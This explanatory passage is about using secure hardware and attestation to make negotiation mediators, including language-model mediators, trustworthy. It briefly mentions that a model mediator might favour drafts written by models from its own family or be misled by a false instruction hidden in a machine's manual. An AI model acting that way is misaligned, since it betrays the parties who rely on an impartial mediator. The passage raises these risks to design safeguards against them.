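Secure hardware can also make a mediator more trustworthy instead of replacing it. For example, a short program inside the hardware could apply the mediator's rule for strong and weak rivals, and both sides could check the code before reporting their strength. The mediator couldn't then relax the rule to rescue a deal.

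A language model could also mediate inside secure hardware when the parties need it to suggest terms that no formula would include. They could verify which model it was and that its instructions didn't reward it for closing sales. But attestation proves only which program is running, so the model might still favour drafts written by models from its own family, or be misled by a false instruction hidden in a machine's manual.

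Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. If the hardware deletes every failed negotiation, the inventor can't tell whether the buyer's agent refused a fair price or the inventor's own agent mistakenly argued for the buyer. The program could release a short reason for the failure, chosen from a fixed list, but each side would learn something about the other's limit even from "price too high". The parties could instead test their agents with made-up secrets, keep the full transcripts, and correct the agents before trusting them with a real invention.
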